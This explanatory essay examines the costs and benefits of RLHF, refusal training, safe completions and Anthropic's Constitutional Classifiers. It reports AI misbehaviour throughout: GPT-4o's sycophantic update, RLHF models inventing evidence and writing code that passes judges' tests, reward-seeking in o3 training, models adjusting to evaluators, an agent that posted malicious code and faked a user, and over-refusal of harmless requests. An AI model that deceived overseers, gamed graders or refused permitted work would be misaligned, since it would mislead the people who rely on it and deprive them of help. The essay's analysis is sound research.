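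Microsoft provided a second comparison within weeks, when it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka took it as a sign that chatbots trained that way would sell badly. But the Bing chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may just have used poor training data. The chatbot could also search the web, and some users planted text there to steer it.

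Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was more like eight to sixteen.

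One commenter suggested a way to reconcile the two men's views of RLHF. RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent terrible ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about the terrible ones. Preventing them would then be both the commercial benefit and part of the safety benefit.

### Whether RLHF had a negative alignment tax

The researcher Beren Millidge makes this point more generally. A model fresh from pretraining can produce almost any kind of text, but nearly all of it is useless for most jobs. Instruction training and RLHF restrict what the model writes, and a much larger share of what remains is worth paying for. Customers are often willing to trade some versatility for reliability. Some abilities, such as planning billions of years ahead, have no commercial value, so a developer could remove them with almost no loss of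 revenue.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its main example. GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than the pretrained model it was built from, the opposite of what we would expect if alignment always lowered performance. The essay expresses hope that researchers will find other techniques like this, so that even developers who care only about capability adopt them.

Several commenters objected, and one argued that RLHF seems to have no cost only because it combines two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness. If a developer told the people comparing answers to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the model would probably become more useful, so harmlessness training does have a cost. The essay's writers replied that RLHF changes far more than a model's willingness to say rude things. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is only about the cost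 of harmlessness training. Anthropic's 2022 experiments on weighting harmlessness support the commenter, though the cost in the largest model was small.

Another commenter pointed out that people use "alignment tax" for two different quantities. One is the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is, and the other is how much harder it is to build a safe AI of world-changing power than a dangerous one. The first could be favourable even if the second were enormous. The writers accepted the distinction and said it was why they wanted techniques that make the safe route more attractive than the dangerous one.

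The sharpest objection was that RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so anyone who judges a model by counting such actions will think it safer than it is. The writers answered that this training still does some good, because without it the leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make a bomb or a biological weapon.

Commercial pressure improves safety only where customers notice the difference, so the counterargument has to be tested on cases where what people like differs from what is good for them.

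### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest such case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses aimed at pleasing users, which flattered them but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health and for those who relied on the model emotionally.

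By then OpenAI's reinforcement learning used many reward signals. They measured whether an answer was correct, helpful or safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

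This can happen even if no single signal is badly wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours honesty. If its weight drops to 40%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours flattery.

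OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, which is what one would expect of a flattering one.
- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.
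- Some expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, to let behavioural problems such as deception block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to try some models with volunteers first.

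The episode fits the counterargument closely. Engineers added a plentiful, easy-to-collect signal of what customers like, and a benefit of the older training shrank while the metrics they tracked looked fine. But the episode lasted less than a week, and OpenAI published an unusually frank account of it. The quick recovery is less reassuring if the next failure is harder to see. Users can see flattery, and OpenAI had usage data and user feedback that weekend. A model that had become slightly more willing to deceive its developers would not have caused the same reaction.

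### Human judges and convincing wrong answers

OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users who weren't trying to grade carefully. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF could also mislead people trying hard to be right.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, one model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another wrote a solution to a difficult problem. The researchers trained both 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and the other was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.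 For programming, they rewarded any solution that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, with bonuses for being right. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. The table shows how it affected the judges' evaluations. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

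| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After task-specific training, the readers' judgements were less accurate than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later answers and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort does not explain the result. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, and its answers contained fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' own tests, even though the judges wrote those tests after the training ended. One of its programs passed every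 test the judge had written but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of training with true correctness as the reward. The models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, which reproduced the weaknesses of hurried human judges, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

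The models were small even for 2024, and a developer would not normally train a programming model on two easy tests. Larger models can often improve by getting more answers right, which these models mostly could not do. RLHF can also make a model more truthful, as it did for InstructGPT. The study is still good evidence about the method, because the researchers did nothing to encourage deception. A detector that was almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on the study's programming model.

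In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano responded to the charge that it hides problems by removing their symptoms. He replied that it also makes them easier to study, because researchers can train a model with weak judges and then check the results with stronger ones. Wen and colleagues later did essentially that. Their findings give a reason to distrust human approval as a measure of RLHF's benefit, since training for approval makes approval less informative.

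### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers also measure safety with standard benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far a model's scores on these benchmarks merely reflect its general ability. If safety scores rise with general ability, a company can present a larger model as safer without having done anything to make it safer.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and combined the results with a method called principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, and here a single number captured about 71% of it. Next they ranked the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two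 rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. (This form assumes no ties.) Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed ones give −100%. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

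Two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. It was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Resistance to attacks that trick a model into harmful answers had a weak negative correlation with capability. Avoiding sycophancy had a correlation of −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter more. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability.

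These correlations compare different models, so they don't measure what RLHF does to any one of them. OpenAI's 2022 experiments compared the same model before and after RLHF, so the large gain in truthfulness cannot have come from a bigger model. A safety property can also be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models do repeat fewer falsehoods, that is good news, and researchers can work on something else. The correlations weaken claims about progress over several years more, because companies changed their models and their training together during that time. Scores for human preference and truthfulness would have risen even if RLHF's contribution to safety had shrunk.

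The sycophancy result also came out nine months before the GPT-4o update. By then, researchers had a test for the behaviour and had published a warning that it got worse as models became more capable. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally too, but the benefit went unmeasured in this case because the company had not made any such test a condition of release.

### Reusing RLHF for checkable answers

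The largest change in how developers use their RLHF software was to train models on grades from a program instead of on human preferences, which is often possible for mathematics and code. The software works equally well either way, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

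*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes reinforcement learning as standard both for aligning models with human values and for improving their reasoning. It also reports that researchers disagree about how much the training adds. Some find that it makes a model better at using abilities it already had but gives it no new kinds of reasoning, and even random rewards can noticeably improve a model's mathematics. Either way, much of the effort that a safety technique attracted now goes into improving capabilities. This might have happened without RLHF, as Christiano would argue, since reinforcement learning is older than RLHF and many people at OpenAI already worked on it.

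Checkable answers remove one of the problems that Wen and colleagues found, because a persuasive argument has no effect on a program that compares numbers. But training can still reward a model for satisfying the grader instead of doing the task, as in the programming experiment, where the reward came from two automatic tests.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, examines whether large-scale training of this kind teaches models to do what they think their grader rewards. The researchers gave models contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured how far their behaviour shifted to match. A model that simply does what it thinks is right should hardly change. To check the method, the researchers trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its grading.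 According to Apollo Research, the trained model's average shift in the grader's favour was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, then applies the method to four stages of the training run that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning ability. The researchers expected reward-seeking to grow during the run, because working out what the grader wants is a reliable way to earn reward on any task, and it did. OpenAI has also described models that, by the end of such training, reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model might correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that passing meant obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones.

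The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the experiment does not show how much reward-seeking remained in the model that customers used. Developers also use the same methods for safety training. OpenAI lists safety among the reward signals for ChatGPT, and its training against covert behaviour greatly reduced that behaviour in o3, at least in tests. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research says that visible misbehaviour is falling in the leading models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or just better at giving graders what they want. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

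### The harder problem

In November 2026 Christiano, who invented RLHF and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto at the invitation of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that both men see RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training rewards a model for a high score and not for helping anyone, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano added that models can notice when someone is testing them. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him as saying that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

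His main example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and then invented a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. This is alarming, but it is only indirect evidence about RLHF. The agent pursued a task by means nobody wanted, and the incident alone does not show which part of its training was responsible.

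The warning also does not mean that RLHF has become less safe. Christiano has held since 2015 that training on human evaluations would run into two difficulties: people cannot reliably judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a model might behave well throughout training and then turn on its overseers too suddenly for them to respond. He worked on RLHF partly because the same machinery is needed for the methods he hoped would deal with these difficulties, such as having AI systems help the human evaluator. In 2023 he wrote that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers should have to argue that their work addresses an important failure.

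The counterargument therefore combines two complaints that need different evidence. Showing that the safety benefit shrank requires measuring the same benefit before and after the commercial tuning. The GPT-4o update comes close to providing that comparison, and the loss in that case was temporary. There is little sign of a lasting decline in what RLHF did well in 2022, which was to stop models from giving answers that an ordinary person would recognise as bad. However, measurement has been patchy enough that a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

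The evidence is much stronger for the complaint that RLHF never addressed the harder problem. Wen and colleagues found that people approved wrong answers from models given a standard version of the training, without commercial tuning. This weakness matters more as models take on work that people cannot easily check. Reward-seeking in o3 grew during a capability training run that used similar methods with different rewards. Counting it as a loss of RLHF's original benefit would be misleading, but it is a risk that came with the success of those methods.

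Adoption might still have helped with the harder problem if the effort it attracted had gone into solving it. Christiano expected AI-assisted judging to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and later said he had been wrong about the model size by a factor of about 100. Waiting for larger models may therefore have mattered more than anything engineers did to RLHF. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

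## Refusal training and the refusal of harmless requests

RLHF made models easier to sell, so the cost of its safety part is hard to isolate. The cost of refusal training is easier to isolate, because its purpose is to prevent harm and a refusal usually gives the customer nothing. Its most visible cost is over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal fell sharply in several model families between 2023 and 2024, and developers report low rates in 2026, though on different tests. A new cost appeared in 2025, when training models to reason at length became standard and researchers found that refusal training could damage that reasoning.

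### Why models refuse harmless requests

A developer usually begins by pairing harmful requests with refusals and training the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing what the developer's policy forbids and answering everything else. The model has to infer from examples which requests to refuse, and a crude rule will get most of the examples right. If the word "kill" appears in training mostly in requests for help with violence, a model that refuses whenever it sees the word will do well in training but will later refuse harmless requests that contain it.

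*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions written to catch rules of this sort. Some use a word with two meanings, as in asking where to buy a can of coke, and others ask about violence in video games. Another 200 questions are close variants that a model should refuse. The researchers read all the answers themselves. The table adds together full refusals and partial ones, in which a model objects but also answers.

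| Model | Harmless questions refused, fully or partly | Harmful questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 59.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 29.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 0.5% |

Meta stopped recommending Llama 2's original system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, after criticism that included an early version of this study. Deleting this one paragraph halved the refusals of harmless requests, and Llama 2 still did not fully answer any of the harmful questions. This is the kind of easy improvement one would expect from the argument for discounting early costs. However, the harmful questions were short and blunt, so the test did not measure whether Llama 2 had become easier to trick.

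Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model relies too much on particular words. They could not check this against the training data, which Meta and Mistral had not published. If they are right, developers can reduce the problem by training on more harmless examples that contain alarming words. They also point out that some over-refusal may be worth tolerating, because a model that helps to plan any massacre as long as it is "for a TV show" is easy to misuse.

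### Over-refusal from 2023 to 2026

By 2024, models such as Llama 3 could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which the researchers picked about 1,000 that at least three of the leading models had refused. The table gives refusal rates on this hard set and the results on a separate set of harmful prompts.

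| Models | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 → January 2024 | 57.4% → 12.7% | Fell, to 62% |
| Llama 2 → 3 → 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 96.0% → 37.7% → 3.0% | Fell |
| Claude 2.1 → 3 Opus → 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% → 91.0% → 43.8% | Stayed high |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro → 1.5 Pro | 9.7% → 88.0% | Rose |

The hard prompts probably exaggerate the improvement because they were selected partly by whether earlier models refused them, which raises those models' refusal rates but not the rates of models released later. On the full set of 80,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 73%, compared with 99.8% of the hard prompts, and the earliest GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%. Some of the fall is real, since Anthropic's tests also showed Claude 3.5 refusing far fewer harmless requests than Claude 3.

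GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the counterargument. Its refusal of harmless prompts fell by more than three quarters, but the last version answered more than a third of the harmful prompts. Across all 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, which suggests that most models were safer only because they refused more prompts of both kinds.

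The trade-off varied between models, though. GPT-4 models were much safer than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and refused harmless prompts about as rarely. A simple instruction to be both helpful and safe made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, but it made Mistral's large model refuse about 20% and 10% more.

Refusal training was already standard in 2023, before most of this decline. It is less clear that adoption caused the decline, because newer models were also more capable and better at understanding context. Developers had a strong reason to work on the problem, since users notice immediately when a model refuses a harmless request. In 2023, one complaint about Claude 2.1 was that it would not "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

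Developers' own figures extend the record to 2026, but they don't use the same test as the earlier figures. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. Harmful compliance mostly stayed low too. Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to its predecessor. However, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its app.

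OpenAI has put more emphasis on resisting attacks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, which a stricter model might also do more often. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, which may limit this problem because other customers need not face the same strictness.

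Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently to their leading models. Companies use different prompts, judges and numbers of attempts, so nobody can calculate a total decline by combining Anthropic's 2026 results with the OR-Bench figures for 2024. Customers may also still be blocked often when a model's over-refusal rate is low, because separate filters can stop a request too. For example, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one independent test suite went from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

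### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it trained models to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training using two requests for the same details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Refusal training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which a malicious user can disguise and an innocent one can express badly.

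The new method grades the answer instead. One reward model scores how well the answer follows the safety policy, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1, and counts useful alternatives and clear explanations as help. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s.

To see why OpenAI multiplies the scores, suppose dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and general advice without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general advice. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous instructions would get 1.0, nearly as much as the 1.1 for the bare refusal.

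Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the version with safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. It was also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. The gain in helpfulness was small on plainly harmless requests, which are the closest thing here to a measure of over-refusal.

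OpenAI had also relaxed the policy. The old rule on illegal activity forbade anything too close to advice or instructions, while the new one forbids answers that would meaningfully help someone do harm. A looser definition of safety can make a model look more helpful without looking less safe. The researchers also asked people who had not seen the policy to judge answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new version.

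OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5. In the company's tests, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on ambiguous prompts and ten on malicious ones, though the two models differed in much more than their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the model trained with safe completions did slightly worse in one category, giving more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these failures were probably less serious.

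This is better evidence for the optimistic argument than the decline in GPT-3.5's refusals, because OpenAI measured the cost and the benefit together and reduced the cost without losing much of the benefit. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift in academic work, with a growing body of research on safe answers that explain and offer alternatives.

### The cost for reasoning models

Over-refusal is a loss on particular requests, but in early 2025 researchers found a broader loss in models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained three openly available reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters and all built from the same ordinary model, on 1,000 examples of refusals. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which had long reasoning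 about each harmful request.

The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. Reasoning accuracy is the average over two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
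| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had undone much of the original model's safety, so the developer of such a model would have to repeat the safety training. DirectRefusal restored safety but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by about seven points and removed only half of the harmful answers. On LIMO, another of the models, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

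These figures are a first measurement of a method that nobody had optimised. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors and included no reasoning problems to help the model keep its skills. Training on a thousand copies of the same short thought may have taught the model to stop thinking. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point drop on it amounts to three answers. DeepSeek's R1, which inspired the experiment, went through a final stage of reinforcement learning that trained helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

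Huang and colleagues suggested that safety training might reduce a model's capabilities less when the examples resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and training on them lowered the GPQA score of the DeepSeek model in the experiment by only one point. However, the training also had a weaker effect on safety, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

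Researchers have since proposed many fixes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including using safety examples that prompt the model to use what it already knows about harm, shortening the reasoning in those examples, and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

A later proposal, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. The model first learns from examples to reason about safety. The researchers then train it with several automatically checkable rewards on problems of moderate difficulty, since a model learns little from problems it always or never gets right. The paper defines the alignment tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays level or improves. A developer using this definition could tell whether the method had removed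 the tax, but not whether safety training had improved reasoning, which would be a negative alignment tax.

### Removing the conflict from each training step

Most of these repairs change the training examples. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* instead changes how the model learns from them. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors on the safety examples. That direction may also increase its errors on something else, and orthogonal gradient projection removes the part of the step that would do so:

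1. The developer picks a small set of examples, about 100 to 200, for each ability to protect. The main experiments used one set for helpfulness and another for truthfulness.
2. Every few steps, the program calculates the gradient of the model's error on each set. A gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the error to rise fastest.
3. It converts these gradients into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one, and drops any that nearly duplicate the others.
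4. For each batch of safety examples, it calculates the safety gradient g and subtracts the part that lies along the protected directions: g′ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ.
5. It updates the parameters with g′ instead of g.

A hypothetical model has only two parameters, a safety gradient of (−3, 4) and one protected direction, (1, 0). An ordinary step of size η changes the parameters by (3η, −4η), which increases the error on the protected ability. Projection removes the gradient's component along the protected direction, leaving g′ = (0, 4). The first parameter then stays the same, but the safety error falls by about 16η per step instead of 25η.

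The calculation is accurate only for small steps, and the protected directions change as the model learns. When the researchers never recalculated them, most of the benefit for factual accuracy disappeared. Projection also removes helpful movement along a protected direction as well as harmful movement.

The experiments used ordinary chat models with up to 8 billion parameters and 10,000 safety examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, standard safety training lowered the score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9, while projection kept it at 64.0. Resistance to harmful requests rose from 44.8 to 95.5 with standard training and to 97.1 with projection. Projection involved more of a trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. It recovered about 14 of the 24 points that the model lost on following instructions under standard training, but resistance to harmful requests was 94.5, compared with 99.9 under standard training,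 and the score on a second safety test was 45.8, compared with 59.4.

The paper's headline figure for Qwen, a rise in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, looks better than these results justify. The figure is an average of the percentage changes on ten tests. On one of them, SimpleQA, the model initially answered only about 3% of the questions correctly. Standard training cut that to 0.5%, while projection kept it at 3.0%. This difference of 2.5 percentage points accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement in the average.

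Projection also lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in ordinary examples took longer still, at 4 hours 5 minutes. As with OpenAI's repair of InstructGPT, the developer lowers the performance tax by accepting a higher development tax.

### The part of the tax that may not shrink

Projection works only if the model can become safer without moving in a direction that an ability depends on. Young's geometric theory implies this will be easier for some abilities than for others. It splits the tax into a part caused by crowding, which shrinks as models get wider, and a part caused by real overlap between safety and an ability, which does not shrink. Young's example of real overlap is persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what the reader believes. Knowledge of chemistry also overlaps with knowledge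 of how to make dangerous compounds.

Suppose that safety has a true overlap of 0.3 with one ability, which adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the tax rate at any width, and no true overlap with 100 others. Making the model four times as wide, from 4,096 to 16,384, would lower the total rate from about 0.114 to 0.096. The developer could then get 95% of the greatest possible safety gain without affecting any ability, up from 94%. If those numbers were typical, scale would remove most of the crowding but make hardly any practical difference.

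The evidence for the split is thin, as Young ran no experiments and one of the earlier findings Young links to the theory adds little. Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, but their benchmarks tested only reasoning, so they could not make that comparison.

Young proposes comparing the tax across model sizes, and the projection experiments happen to do this on a small scale, with Qwen models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After supervised safety training, the models lost 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points on following instructions, which shows no decline with size. After DPO, the losses did shrink with size, from 6.5 to 2.2 to 1.1 points, but the larger models may have lost less because their safety improved less. Resistance to harmful requests rose by 36 points in the smallest model and by only 17 and 19 in the larger ones.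 A proper test would have to compare models at the same level of safety.

### Which repairs reached commercial models

The company that developed safe completions put the method straight into a major product because it also made that product. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had described a similar approach for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which favored answers that both complied with policy and were more helpful. Customers benefit directly from this kind of improvement, which may be why it spread.

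No leading developer is publicly known to use gradient projection or the other academic repairs, and Huang and colleagues made the same observation in 2025 about several earlier proposals for safety training. The largest companies may not need them. For o1 and o3, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about the written safety policy before it answers, so safety training exercises the model's reasoning instead of cutting it short as DirectRefusal did.

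Outsiders can't easily tell whether this avoids the loss in reasoning ability. They would need published mathematics and programming scores for two versions of a commercial model, one with safety training and one without. OpenAI's controlled experiment came close, but both models had safety training, and the researchers compared them on safety and helpfulness.

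## Anthropic's misuse classifiers, from 24% extra computing to about 1%

The burden of a filter that runs alongside a model is easier to measure than that of safety training, because the developer can count the computing the filter uses and the requests it blocks. Anthropic has published both figures for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The extra computing fell from 23.7% in January 2025 to about 1% a year later, mostly because researchers redesigned the system. Testers found no sign that the filter had become easier to get past. Refusals fell much less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests, and when the company widened its filters in June 2026, people asking about biology triggered them constantly.

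### How the classifiers work

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will sometimes answer them if the user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers are separate language models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and block it. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Anthropic expects that someone building such a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would be much less useful.

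*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains the classifiers. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but explaining how to purify a restricted chemical is not. Anthropic then uses a language model without harmlessness training to write many requests and answers of both kinds, and translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples and from ordinary harmless requests. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's prompt. Another scored the answer after every token, which let users read the answer as the model wrote it, and cut it off if the score passed a threshold.

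### From 44% of traffic to under 2%

The prototype was not usable as a product. Anthropic built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding, and set them for maximum protection. The classifiers blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, but they were very hard to beat. Although 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, none of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

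Sharma and colleagues then reduced refusals by listing many more harmless topics in the constitution, varying the training data further and resetting the thresholds. They reduced computing by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. For the same range of weapons, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. The better-known figures, 23.7% extra computing and a 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals, are for a version that covered only chemical weapons.

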